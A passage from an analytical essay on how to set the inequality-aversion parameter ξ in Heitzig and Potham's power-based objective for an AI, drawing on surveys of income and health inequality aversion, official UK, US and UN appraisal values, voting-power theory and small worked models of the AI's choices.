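| Agreement, rescaled to 0–1 (2016) | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The figures in the first two rows measure the percentage of income or health a person would give up to reduce relative inequality by 1%, which is different from Atkinson's ε. Someone indifferent between the two income ranges scores 0.36 on this scale but has an ε of about 2.7 if incomes are spread evenly over each range. Using 0.36 as ε would therefore make a strongly averse person appear nearly neutral.

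The averages also describe very few people, which makes them a poor guide for an AI. When people chose between societies, the most common answers were strongly for equality or strongly for inequality, and about 10% of people contradicted themselves in the follow-up. According to Costa-Font and Cowell, Hurley and colleagues (2020) found a similar split in Ontario. There too, people were on average more averse to income inequality than to health inequality, but they objected most to health inequality that followed income.

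### Estimates for health

Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) reported a larger number in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*. They told participants that the richest fifth of people in England could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. Participants then chose between Program A, which would give the rich 7 more years and the poor 3, and Program B, which would give the rich 3 and the poor 8. In six further choices, the researchers gradually reduced the poor's gain from B. They calculated a median ε of 10.95 from 244 usable sets of answers, weighted to represent the population.

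A person with that value is indifferent between the programs when B gives the poor 3.5 years. They would have the rich forgo four years so that the poor could gain another half year. They give a small gain to the poorest fifth about seven times the weight of the same gain to the richest fifth.

The ε near 11 for health is higher than the income estimates of 1 or 2 mostly because the health gap is smaller. The richest fifth have only 1.19 times as many healthy years as the poorest, so giving the poorest seven times the weight of the richest requires an ε of about 11. In the Finnish tax question, where the ratio was four, an ε of 1.4 gives the same weight. People may have a rough sense of how much more the badly off should count, and apply it to whatever gap the researcher describes. If they do, it would be better to compare this weight across goods than to compare ε.

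Not everyone's answers fit a positive ε. About 16% of respondents preferred to give more health to the rich, which requires a negative value. Another 27% chose B even when it gave the poor less than A did. No value of ε fits their answers, because under every rule in the family an outcome is worse if everyone has less. Fewer than 3% cared only about the total, and about 4% followed maximin.

Robson and colleagues compare their result with earlier studies that used the same basic questionnaire. Dolan and Tsuchiya's English study implied an ε of 28.9, or a weight of about 166 at this gap. In two Spanish studies the median person chose B every time, so no ε could be calculated. Robson and colleagues think their slower, more reflective approach, which included showing participants a video presenting different points of view, may have reduced extreme answers. They also suspect people give more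 egalitarian answers face to face than online.

The way a survey is presented can be enough to change a decision. Cookson and colleagues (2018) tested two teaching aids, a video and a spreadsheet that showed people what their answers implied. Costa-Font and Cowell report that people still gave the poorest fifth more weight than the richest, 2.6 times as much after one aid and 7.0 times after the other. At a gap of 62 to 74 years, those weights correspond to an ε of about 5.4 and 11. In an English study of bowel cancer screening, reminders sent to everyone gained 4,000 years of healthy life per 100,000 people, and reminders aimed at poor areas gained 3,850. The targeted reminders are better if ε is above 8, so the lower weight would favor the universal program and the higher weight would favor the targeted one.

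### Choosing for a group

*How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants had nothing at stake. They chose which one of four drinks a hotel manager should serve to both of two guests, based on the guests' ratings of how much they enjoyed each drink. Each participant made 20 such choices. The task had five versions, with 33 to 36 people recruited online for each. The manager was a person or a robot, and the guests were described as friends, strangers or simply guests. In the last version, the participant was one of the guests but didn't know which.

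The researchers tested how well four rules explained the choices: maximize the total, maximize the lower score (maximin), minimize the difference, or maximize the highest score. Maximin explained the choices best in the four versions where participants chose for others, and it made little difference whether the manager was a robot. When participants were guests themselves, the results were mixed. A model fitted to all participants' choices gave maximin a weight of 0.52 and maximizing the total a weight of 0.48.

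This does not mean that people want an unlimited ξ. In one set of drinks, the guests' scores were 3 and 4 for the first drink, 5 and 8 for the second, 4 and 11 for the third, and 2 and 12 for the fourth. The total picks the third drink. Maximin picks the second, but so does Atkinson's rule at any ε above about 1.5. The four candidate rules included nothing between the total and maximin, so a participant with an ε of 3 could easily have looked like a maximin follower. The scores were also small and all positive, so no participant had to refuse thousands of people a large benefit to spare one person a small loss.

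In later experiments, participants chose two or three drinks in a row for the same guests. Gates and colleagues found that participants considered each guest's total over all the drinks rather than each drink separately. Heitzig and Potham's main formula instead combines people at each moment and then combines moments. Suppose two people alternate, with one having 1 bit while the other has 2. At ξ = 1, P is 0.42 throughout, whereas it would be 0.5 if both always had 1.5 bits. A person who compared totals would rate the two arrangements equally. Heitzig and Potham also describe an alternative order of aggregation, and these results are a reason to take it seriously.

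### What people will pay to decide for themselves

The experiments closest to power are about decision rights. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz tested whether people value making a decision for its own sake. Participants could keep control of a decision that affected their earnings or delegate it to someone else. The researchers found the point at which each participant was just willing to delegate. They then had the same participants value the gambles that came with keeping control and with delegating, this time with no decision attached. If participants cared only about money, they would have valued the two gambles equally. On average they valued the delegation gamble more, so they had been giving up money to stay in control.

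In a later experiment, Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel separated several reasons for wanting control. A wish to be free from other people's interference explained more of the value participants placed on control than a wish for freedom of choice or for power over others. This result fits Pettit's emphasis on domination better than it fits a count of attainable goals, which treats human and natural obstacles alike.

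These experiments measure what a right is worth to the person who holds it, not whether it would be better for someone else to have it, so they don't yield an inequality-aversion parameter. For ξ, it would help to know how the value of one more choice changes with the number of choices a person already has, because the case for the transfer principle in bits depends on this. No survey or experiment seems to have estimated an inequality-aversion parameter for power, whether power means options, decision rights or political influence.

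### From income or health to power

A value of ξ taken from the existing studies therefore has to come from another good. For income, the simplest conversion assumes that a person's options grow as a power of their income, so that X is proportional to m^a for income m and some positive a. Doubling someone's income then multiplies their options by 2^a. Atkinson's rule for income depends on m^(1−ε), and the rule for power depends on X^(−ξ), which is proportional to m^(−aξ). The two rules rank all distributions alike when the exponents are equal, which gives

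ξ = (ε − 1) / a.

If a is 1, an ε of 0.5 corresponds to a ξ of −0.5, an ε of 1.5 to 0.5, and an ε of 3 to 2. If a is 0.5, an ε of 3 corresponds to a ξ of 4. The exponent a is unknown, but it doesn't affect the sign of ξ, which is positive when ε is above 1 and negative when ε is below 1. In the estimates collected by Del Campo and colleagues, questions about whole distributions mostly imply a positive ξ, while questions about particular transfers mostly imply a negative one. The income studies therefore don't establish the sign of ξ, which Heitzig and Potham's axioms require to be positive.

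The conversion also assumes that income inequality matters only because of the options that money provides. People may object to poverty because it means hunger and cold. Their ε would then reflect how bad those things are, and would be weak evidence of how much they object to inequality between someone with 1,000 options and someone with a million. If bits rather than options grow in proportion to money, as Heitzig and Potham find plausible, the formula doesn't apply.

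From the health studies, we could carry over the weight to power instead of ε. Suppose people would also give the weaker of two groups seven times the weight of the stronger when distributing power. The ξ this implies depends on how many bits separate the groups, and on whether the weight applies to each bit or to each option gained.

| Gap between the groups | ξ if the weight is per bit | ξ if the weight is per option |
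|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 bits | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 10 bits | 0.3 | −0.7 |

Robson and colleagues' other estimate raises the same difficulty. It comes from a rule with constant absolute aversion, named after the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, which has the same form in years of health as P has in bits. The median parameter was 0.15 per year, or 0.0125 per month. To get a value per bit, we would have to decide how many healthy years count as one bit, and the survey gives no basis for that choice.

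Two more conditions would have to hold. First, answers about income would have to express only concern for others. If they also express caution, using them for ξ counts the caution twice, because Heitzig and Potham's objective has a separate parameter for uncertainty. Second, the source of an inequality would have to be irrelevant. In Costa-Font and Cowell's ratings, people who attributed success entirely to effort scored 0.28 lower on income inequality, on a 0-to-1 scale, than people who attributed it entirely to luck. People may likewise view an elected mayor's power differently from an heir's, but P cannot reflect that difference because of the axiom of individualism.

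None of these conditions looks secure, and some are probably false. The surveys do give evidence that many people want the badly off to count for more, and want a robot to weigh them this way too. Estimating a numerical value for ξ requires asking people about power.

### A survey about unequal power

The questions should describe options that people can picture. Suppose one person has 640 jobs open to them and another, equally qualified, has 80, a gap of 3 bits. An AI could change the rules so that the first person loses 320 jobs and the second gains some. How many would the second person have to gain for the change to be worthwhile? If nothing else differs between the two people, each answer corresponds to a value of ξ.

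| New jobs needed | ξ |
|---|---|
| 187 | −0.5 |
| 80 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |

Researchers could offer each person one of these numbers, as in Finland, or change the number until the person switches, as in England. They should do both, because a value that depends on the method is of little use to designers. In some versions, they should offer the second person nothing, or take jobs from both, to find out how many people want equality even when nobody gains from it.

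Repeating the question with 64 and 8 jobs would test axiom P5, under which anyone who asked for 30 jobs in the first case should ask for 3 in the second. People who see a special danger in having few options would accept fewer than 3. A version with a gap of 10 bits would show whether people use the same ξ for different gaps or, as the health and income results suggest, give a similar weight whatever the gap. Adding an unaffected third person, at the top in some versions and at the bottom in others, would test separability.

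The wording has to vary too. A person's power could be described as 32 combinations of job and town or as five independent yes-or-no decisions, both of which are 5 bits. The 80 jobs could be in one trade or in 80 different ones. If the answers change a lot between versions, people are not responding to the number of options, and fitting ξ more precisely won't help. Other versions could vary whether the weaker person's options depend on the stronger person or on chance, and whether the stronger person inherited the advantage, earned it or won it in an election.

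Respondents should judge cases in which they have no stake, so that self-interest doesn't affect their answers. Researchers should separately ask them which gambles over their own options they would accept, so that the effect of risk aversion can be subtracted. A laboratory version could use real choices. Some participants would pick a reward from a menu, and others, who gain nothing either way, would decide whose menu to lengthen and whose to shorten. The menus would need many rewards that people like about equally, since otherwise one favorite could matter more than the number of rewards.

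The sample should cover several countries, because an AI of this kind would act on people who disagree about fairness. Researchers should publish the whole distribution of answers, including the share of people who can't say. If the answers fall into two opposed groups, as they did in England and Ontario, the median could shift a long way when a few people change their minds.

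## Values found in official guidance and voting systems

Without a survey about power, designers might look to governments for a value. Several public bodies have had to choose an inequality-aversion parameter for income, and they publish their choices with their reasons. Constitutions and treaties also distribute one kind of power directly by setting how many votes each person or country gets.

### The UK Treasury's Green Book

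British officials use the Treasury's Green Book to compare the costs and benefits of public projects. Two of the calculations depend on how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. Discounting uses this rate because it assumes that people will be richer in the future. Welfare weights use it as the parameter ε, multiplying a group's gains and losses by (group's median income / national median income)^(−ε).

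For discounting, HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (February 2026) sets the parameter to 1.0. It lists three values from "available evidence": 1.3 from a study of income and well-being, 1.5 from a pooled estimate for the UK, and 1.0 from the 2003 edition of the Green Book. So the only support it gives for 1.0 is that the Treasury already used it. For welfare weights, the 2022 edition of the Green Book used 1.3.

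The economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom reviewed these numbers for the Treasury in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (June 2026) and recommended 1.25 for both purposes. They gave the most weight to evidence from social choices, well-being and informed judgment. UK estimates clustered around 1.5, while the median answer in their own survey was 1 overall and 1.4 among experts. They call the result "a deliberate social calibration" and acknowledge that aversion to inequality between people differs from aversion to inequality between dates. They recommend one value for both because it is simpler.

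In the autumn the Treasury cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. The Treasury accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026). The new rate is compatible with a parameter of either 1.0 or 1.25. Freeman and Groom reached 3% using 1.25 and a new treatment of risk, but the Treasury's old formula also gives 3% with a parameter of 1.0 if expected growth falls from 2% to 1.5%.

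### The US weights of 2023

In November 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analyzing regulations, and for the first time offered agencies a set of distributional weights. The formula has the same form as the British one, with ε = 1.4. A dollar to a household with half the median income counts 2.6 times as much as a dollar to one at the median, and a dollar to a household with twice the median counts 0.38 times as much.

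According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024. The Trump administration rescinded it in early 2025, so agencies had little time to use the weights. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) describes the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, which a Food and Drug Administration official worked on in 2024.

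Specialists had criticized the weights before the change of government ended them. OMB had asked nine peer reviewers to comment on the draft, and *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) argues that most of them thought the distributional changes ill-advised. *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* argues that the weights would protect people unequally. Agencies value a lower risk of death by what people would pay for it, and richer people would pay more. If this amount rose with income exactly as fast as the weights fell, the two would cancel and every life would count equally, but the paper argues that the evidence does not support this. For example, if people would pay in proportion to their income, saving someone with twice the median income would count 24% less than saving someone at the median.

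### The UN's adjusted index

Since 2010, the United Nations Development Programme has published an inequality-adjusted version of its Human Development Index. The ordinary index combines life expectancy, schooling and income. The adjusted version reduces each of these for inequality, using Atkinson's measure with ε = 1, which amounts to using the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean.

Setting ε = 1 is convenient because the ordinary index already combines its three parts with a geometric mean, so statisticians get the same result whether they average over people or over the three parts first. That matters because the data on health, schooling and income often come from different surveys, which don't show who has little of all three. But a geometric mean is zero if anyone has nothing, so the statisticians add a year to everyone's schooling and replace incomes of zero with a small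 positive amount.

The UN uses the same value for life expectancy as for income, although Robson and colleagues' survey in England put ε for health near 11. The British Treasury, by contrast, still discounted effects on health at 1.5% in February 2026, leaving out the part of the rate that depends on the parameter because it holds that an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. Neither practice gives designers a reason to apply a value for income to power.

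### What the official values would mean for ξ

If people's options grow as a power a of their income, then ξ = (ε − 1)/a, as before. The table applies this conversion to the official values.

| Source of the value | ε | Weight at half the median income | ξ if a = 1 | ξ if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK discounting guidance, February 2026 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| UN adjusted index | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
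| Freeman and Groom's recommendation | 1.25 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| UK welfare weights, 2022 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| US weights, 2023 to 2025 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

All of these values are below the ξ of 1 that Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025, and two are exactly zero, which their axioms exclude. A designer who wanted to justify ξ = 1 by official guidance would need an a of 0.4 or less, meaning that doubling someone's income gives them at most a third more options.

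The official reasoning is a bigger obstacle than the conversion. OMB and the Treasury weight a poor person's dollar more heavily because they think it adds more to that person's well-being, without claiming that the well-being of the poor matters more. Freeman and Groom note that a planner could also prefer equality of well-being itself, but that the Treasury's framework leaves this preference out because it simply adds up well-being. The same reasoning could justify a value for ξ only if designers knew how much less an extra option is worth to someone who already has many, and they can't learn that from official work on income.

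### Climate policy, where one number did three jobs

The effects of choosing a value are easiest to see in climate economics. The social cost of carbon is the money value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Much of that damage will occur far in the future, so the estimate depends heavily on the discount rate, which many economists calculate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

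discount rate = pure time preference + (parameter × growth in consumption per person).

A higher parameter gives less weight to losses suffered by richer future people, but economists can also use it to compare countries, in which case a higher value gives more weight to losses in poor ones. Suppose £100 of damage happens a century from now, consumption everywhere grows by 1.5% a year, and pure time preference is 0.5%. The table shows how large a cost to someone in a rich country today would be equally bad.

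| Parameter | Victim in the same rich country | Victim in a country with a tenth of the income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £14 | £137 |
| 1.25 | £9 | £168 |
| 1.5 | £7 | £206 |
| 2 | £3 | £309 |

Raising the parameter from 1 to 2 cuts the first figure by more than three quarters and more than doubles the second. This happens because a century of growth makes the rich country's people 4.4 times as rich as the person paying today, while the poor country's people, who start with a tenth as much as that person, still end up with less than half as much. An economist who knows only that a government has become more averse to inequality therefore can't say whether its carbon price should go up or down.

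Published estimates of the cost of carbon emissions vary with the parameter. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $120 with a parameter of 1.42, $190 with 1.24 and $340 with 1.02. The agency also lowered pure time preference across these estimates, from 0.46% to almost zero, so the parameter accounts for only part of the difference. In 2009, David Anthoff, Richard Tol and Gary Yohe varied both numbers much more widely and obtained estimates from zero to $120,000 per tonne of carbon. When they kept only values that matched observed behavior, the expected cost was about $60, and allowing for income differences between countries raised it to over $200.

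Who bears climate damage within a country matters too. *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes* (2017) compares how such factors affect carbon prices, using a model in which each world region has richer and poorer people. Francis Dennig and colleagues introduced the model in 2015 and found that future damage justifies much more effort to cut emissions if it falls mainly on the poor than if it is proportional to income.

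In the standard model, the same parameter measures aversion to risk, to inequality between people in different places and to inequality over time. Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009), in *Siblings, not triplets*, surveyed more than 3,000 people to test whether their attitudes to the three match. (The first author is Giles Atkinson, not the Anthony Atkinson who introduced ε.) The answers were only weakly correlated, so people who strongly disliked risk were only slightly more likely than others to strongly dislike inequality.

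Freeman and Groom defend a common value partly by citing similar UK estimates from different methods: about 1.5 from taxes, 1.6 from how consumption responds to interest rates and 2.2 from insurance. These estimates don't contradict the survey, because averages for a whole country can be close even if the people most averse to risk are not the ones most averse to inequality. But the averages concern money, and nothing suggests that they would also be close for power.

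An AI's designers have less excuse for merging the parameters, since software can handle several numbers as easily as one. Heitzig and Potham keep them separate, although the effect of ξ on the AI's choices still depends on η, and vice versa.

### One person, one vote

Voting rules are more directly relevant than income because they distribute power itself. But a country's choice to give everyone an equal vote reveals almost nothing about how averse it is to inequality, even though it looks like a sign of strong aversion.

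In Penrose and Banzhaf's model, where everyone else votes at random, a voter's power equals the share of votes in which they are on the winning side minus the share in which they are on the losing side. Total power is therefore the average number of winners minus the average number of losers. However people vote, this difference is greatest when the larger side wins, so no voting rule gives a higher total than simple majority with equal votes. Majority rule also distributes the total equally. It is therefore best at every ε from 0, where only the total matters, up to maximin, so choosing it doesn't show how much someone cares about inequality.

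Heitzig and Potham's measure ranks majority rule above unanimity for three shareholders but below it for five. With the same three goals as before and ζ = 2, each of three shareholders has 2.125 effective options under majority rule and 2.06 under unanimity. With five shareholders, each has 1.95 under majority rule and 2.004 under unanimity. The ranking changes because each voter's chance of getting their way under majority rule shrinks toward one half as the group grows, while a veto always works. Everyone has equal power under both rules, so changing ξ makes no difference. An AI that ranked these rules by P would prefer to give everyone a veto in any group of five or more, unless its list of goals accounted for what a group can't do when it is deadlocked.

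### Penrose's square-root rule

Giving every citizen equal influence is harder when countries vote as blocs in a council. Penrose worked out how much voting power each country would need. If the other voters decide by tossing coins, the chance that one person's vote decides a national election among N people is about √(2/(πN)). That is 1 in 1,250 in a country of one million and 1 in 2,500 in a country of four million. The larger country's delegate therefore needs twice the power in the council, although the country has four times the population. In general, power should be proportional to the square root of population.

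Poland pressed for a square-root system during the European Union's treaty negotiations in 2007. For most Council decisions, the member states instead kept a double majority, which requires the support of 55% of states representing 65% of the population.

The square-root rule, like equal suffrage, seems egalitarian but also does well on citizens' total power. In the coin-tossing model, the average gap between winners and losers within a country is proportional to √N. Total power is therefore highest when the council sides with whichever group of countries has the larger sum of square roots. When there are many countries and none is dominant, the same weights also make citizens' power nearly equal. The rule is therefore compatible with almost any degree of inequality aversion, including zero.

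The dispute between defenders of square-root weights and defenders of proportional weights is about how people vote, and the two sides can agree entirely about equality. In 2004, Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested the coin-tossing model against US and European elections and rejected it. They found that the chance of casting the deciding vote was roughly proportional to 1/N, in which case each country should have power in proportion to its population.

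### Seats in the European Parliament

The allocation of seats in the European Parliament does appear to involve a trade-off. The EU treaty requires "degressive proportionality", under which larger countries get more seats but fewer per person. No country may have fewer than 6 seats or more than 96. Since 2024, Germany has had 96 of the 720 seats and Malta 6, so a German member represents nearly ten times as many people as a Maltese one.

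Yukio Koriyama and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for such a system in *Optimal Apportionment* (2013). They assume that people benefit when collective decisions match their wishes more often, but that each increase in this frequency is worth less than the one before. Citizens of a large country get their way more often because their country carries more weight, so an extra success is worth less to them. The total benefit is therefore highest when smaller countries have more weight per person. If extra successes were always worth the same, the best weights would be proportional to population.

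This argument lets us work backwards from the seats to an aversion parameter. Suppose each country's members voted as a bloc and always agreed with their own citizens, and proposals passed by simple majority. If the value of an extra success falls as q^(−ε), where q is the frequency of success, the best weight for a country is its population times q^(−ε). The table shows approximate results for three countries, each compared with Germany. The last column uses ζ = 2, so the options a vote gives someone grow with the square of q, and assumes that people's other options are equal and independent of the vote.

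| Country | People per seat | How often citizens get their way | Implied ε | Implied ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 880,000 | 72% | | |
| Spain | 790,000 | 63% | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Netherlands | 570,000 | 56% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Malta | 90,000 | 51% | 6.7 | 2.9 |

No single value of ξ fits, because the comparison with Spain implies a slightly negative one and the comparison with Malta implies a very high one. Nobody negotiating the treaty had a parameter in mind. Malta's six seats come from the minimum, which works more like a floor than a weight, and members vote mostly with their party groups rather than their countries. The calculation is still useful because it shows that we can always infer a parameter from a compromise, but its value can depend almost entirely on which part of the compromise we look at.

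### Learning the parameter from past decisions

Economists have long drawn such inferences from taxes. If a government sets taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of well-being, then

ε = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate).

If taxes are assumed to demand an equal sacrifice of well-being from everyone, then paying 20% of one's income in tax, and 30% of the last pound, implies an ε of 1.6. A flat tax always implies 1. The estimate of about 1.5 from British taxes comes from this method, but Freeman and Groom warn against taking it literally. Tax rates also reflect how much money the government needs, how easily people avoid paying, and political bargaining. No one can test the assumption of equal sacrifice without first assuming a formula for well-being.

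Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues developed a more general method in *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024). They assume that a decision maker ranks outcomes by a generalized mean, possibly with a different weight for each person, and ask how many past judgments a learning program needs to recover the exponent p.

In one of the two tasks studied, the program sees how well off each person would be under a policy and the decision maker's overall score for it. The generalized mean always rises with p when people are unequally well off, so one example is enough to find p if the weights are known and the score is exact. An official who judged that three people having 2, 8 and 64 options was as good as each having 4.7 would have p = −1, and therefore ξ = 1.

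In the other task, the program is given only which of two policies the decision maker preferred. Each choice rules out some values of ξ. In the earlier comparison, someone who prefers 0 and 6 bits to 1 and 2 bits must have a ξ below about 0.62. Choices with other switching points narrow the range further. This task is closer to real life, since officials rarely score their decisions but do leave a record of them.

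The main result is about sample complexity, the number of examples the program needs for a given accuracy. If everyone's weight is known, the bound for scores doesn't depend on the number of people, and the bound for comparisons grows only with its logarithm, so going from a thousand people to a million roughly doubles it. If the program must also learn a weight for each person, the same increase raises the bound for comparisons about 2,000-fold. Designers who accept Heitzig and Potham's anonymity axiom give everyone the same weight, so they face the easier problem. If a quarter of the recorded choices are wrong at random, the bound is four times as high, and if 40% are wrong, it is 25 times as high.

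Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method on data from a US nonprofit that sends donated food to hundreds of organizations. An earlier project had estimated how much each of 18 people involved, including donors, volunteers and staff, valued each possible recipient. But the judgments the program had to learn were artificial. The researchers picked an exponent, p, and a set of weights, used them to generate scores or choices, added noise, and checked whether the program could recover the exponent and weights. With scores and p = 2.72, its estimates of p became more accurate as the noise fell and the number of examples grew. With choices and p = −1.62, the estimates of p varied more, although the program still predicted choices well. The researchers suggest that changing p affects how well the rule fits the choices less when p is negative. In a further test with p = 1.62, the estimates did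 vary less.

That is a problem for anyone who wants to learn ξ, because every positive ξ corresponds to a negative p. But if several values fit the decisions about equally well, choosing the wrong one may matter little for decisions like those in the record, though an AI would also face different ones, such as cases with much wider gaps in power.

The tests also assume that the decisions follow a generalized mean. Pardeshi and colleagues think that restricting the method to this family reduces the risk of learning a badly mistaken rule, because the family follows from reasonable axioms. The restriction reduces that risk only if the decision maker obeys the axioms. Fitting a generalized mean to the seats in the European Parliament would give an exponent, probably between those implied by Spain and Malta, but would miss the minimum of six seats. If an official protects a floor of basic rights,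 the fitted exponent will likewise depend on how many of the recorded cases came near the floor.

Wrong assumptions about weights can also mislead. Suppose a city official always sides with tenants against landlords, and in every recorded case the tenant has less power. Someone who assumes equal weights will conclude that the official is averse to inequality. Only a case in which the tenant has more power could show whether the official was responding to power or to the parties' roles.

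Even a perfect fit would only describe what the decision maker did. Pardeshi and colleagues propose, as one use, imitating a successful decision maker, but judging success already requires a standard for outcomes, and that standard would include a view about inequality. The official values can't supply it either, because habit and convenience heavily influenced them.

Official practice offers more guidance on procedure. Freeman and Groom want officials to publish both weighted and unweighted appraisal results wherever distribution matters, so that anyone can see what the weights changed. The University of York reports that the Treasury has committed to reviewing the discount rate every five years. Designers of an AI could likewise publish results with and without the weighting from ξ and review ξ regularly, whatever value they start from.

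## Calculations in small models of an AI's choices

Publishing results with and without weights is informative only if the weights sometimes change the decision. Health economists often check this by calculating a switching value, the degree of inequality aversion at which the preferred policy changes. The switching value was an ε of 8 for the bowel cancer reminders that Robson and colleagues discuss. *Efficiency and equity of community-based falls prevention pathways* compares services that help older people avoid falls. If a year in full health is worth £20,000, one strategy is best at every ε in the study. At £30,000, the same strategy is best at an ε of 0 or 5, but another ranks above it at 11. *Medicaid Expansion Among Nonelderly Adults and Cardiovascular Disease* uses a low ε of 0.5. It also calculates how high ε would have to be to justify expanding Medicaid, the US public health insurance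 program for people on low incomes, if the expansion would otherwise be rejected.

An AI's designers can find the values of ξ at which its choice switches by using models small enough to work through by hand. Heitzig and Potham analyzed two such models, a resource split and a case of possible self-harm, but gave numbers only for ξ and η at or near 1. The figures for other values were calculated from their formulas. The example with 100 people applies their formula to a case they don't discuss.

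### Splitting one unit of a resource

Suppose an AI can divide one unit of a resource between two people, and that m units give a person f(m) bits of power. Maximizing P means choosing the split with the smallest value of

2^(−ξf(m)) + 2^(−ξf(1 − m)).

The AI splits the resource equally at every positive ξ if power grows in proportion to the resource or more slowly. If f(m) = m, for example, the sum at ξ = 1 is 1.41 with an equal split and 1.5 if one person gets everything. Heitzig and Potham also find an equal split at every positive ξ in a model where power is neither concave nor convex in money. In that model, the world has many yes-or-no features, and someone decides each by tossing a coin unless paid one unit to choose. In all these cases, designers only need to know that ξ is positive.

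The value of ξ starts to matter when each additional unit of a resource is more useful to a person than the last. In Heitzig and Potham's example, f(m) = m², an equal split between two people gives each a quarter of a bit, while allocating everything to one person leaves them with 1 bit and the other with 0.

| ξ | Sum if split equally | Sum if one person gets everything | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
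| 1 | 1.68 | 1.50 | everything to one |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.25 | everything to one |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.13 | everything to one |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.06 | equal split |

Heitzig and Potham report the result for ξ = 1. We find the switching value by setting the two sums equal. Writing y for 2^(−ξ/4) gives 2y = 1 + y⁴, which holds at y ≈ 0.544, or ξ ≈ 3.52. No intermediate split is best at any ξ, so the AI switches directly from giving one person everything to giving each person half. A designer who raised ξ from 1 to 3 hoping for a somewhat fairer split would see no change.

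Heitzig and Potham also try a slightly different function, f(m) = m² + 0.1 ln m, under which a person's power falls without limit as their share approaches zero. The split then evens out gradually as ξ rises. The AI gives one person about 14% of the resource at ξ = 1, and this smaller share grows to about 30% at ξ = 1.5 and reaches half at about ξ = 1.6.

The switching value of 3.52 also depends on how much there is to share. With two units and f(m) = m², either one person could have 4 bits or both could have 1 bit each, and the AI switches to an equal split at ξ ≈ 0.88. At ξ = 1, it would therefore give one unit entirely to one person but divide two units equally.

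If one of the two people starts with slightly more than the other, and the resource adds to what they have, the AI gives the whole unit to the weaker person at every positive ξ. It chooses the recipient arbitrarily only when the two start out equal.

### Ninety-nine winners and one loser

Now suppose that 100 people have 6 bits each, or 64 options. An AI could take an action that gives 99 of them 2 more bits each and cuts the last person to 1 bit. Without the action, the sum inside P is 100 × 2^(−6ξ). With it, the sum is 99 × 2^(−8ξ) + 2^(−ξ).

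| ξ | Sum without the action | Sum with the action | Action is as good as everyone having | Chance that the AI acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 6.89 | 7.7 bits | 96% |
| 1 | 1.56 | 0.89 | 6.8 bits | 96% |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 5.4 bits | 3% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 4.3 bits | under 0.001% |

The smaller sum is better, so the action improves things at ξ = 1 and makes them worse at ξ = 1.5. The switch happens at about ξ = 1.28. The last column reflects the fact that Heitzig and Potham's AI does not always take the top-scoring action. In their 2025 version, the chance of an action is proportional to its sum raised to the power −ηβ, where β sets how strictly the AI maximizes. With their settings of η = 1.1 and β = 5, the AI would still take the action about 3% of the time at ξ = 1.5, and about half the time near the switching value.

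The switching value depends strongly on how much power the loser keeps. If that person fell only to 4 bits, it would be 3.31. If they fell to 0 bits, it would be 1.04. At ξ = 1, the AI would therefore leave one person with no choice at all to give 99 others four times as many options. The size of the gains matters less once they are substantial. Unlimited gains for the 99 would raise the switching value only from 1.28 to 1.33.

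The number of winners matters too.

| People in total, one of whom loses | Switching value of ξ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 1.28 |
| 1,000 | 1.97 |
| 1 million | 3.99 |
| 8 billion | 6.58 |

If designers tested an AI on 100 simulated people and chose ξ = 1.5, they would see it refuse. In a town of 1,000, the same AI would do to one resident what it refused to do in the test. The value of ξ at which the AI switches grows only with the logarithm of the population, but a value chosen in a small test still may not make it refuse in a large deployment.

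The calculation also doesn't depend on whether the same person loses every day. Suppose the action is a night watch that protects a village of 100, and the person on duty has 1 bit of power that day while everyone else has 8. The villagers could take turns, or the same person could always be on duty. Heitzig and Potham's main formula ranks the two arrangements equally because it combines people's power at each moment before it combines the moments. At ξ = 1 it ranks both arrangements above having no watch, and at ξ = 1.5 it ranks both below.

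Their alternative order of aggregation, which first works out each person's power over time, does distinguish the rota from the permanent watchman. Over a period short enough that discounting doesn't matter, taking turns gives every villager 99 good days and one bad one. Since everyone's record is the same, ξ has no effect, and the watch is worthwhile if η is below 1.28. If one person is always on duty, the product ξη must be below 1.28 instead. At ξ = 1.5 and η = 1.1, the AI would therefore accept the rota and reject the permanent watchman, as most people probably would. Heitzig and Potham prefer the main order for practical reasons. It provides a running measure of everyone's present power, which an AI can use as a reward signal in training, and economists who study growth and climate usually combine people and time in that order.

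### One person and a dangerous pill

The parameter ξ affects what an AI does even when it deals with only one person. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI that could give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but the person might take it, which would leave them with only one option from then on.

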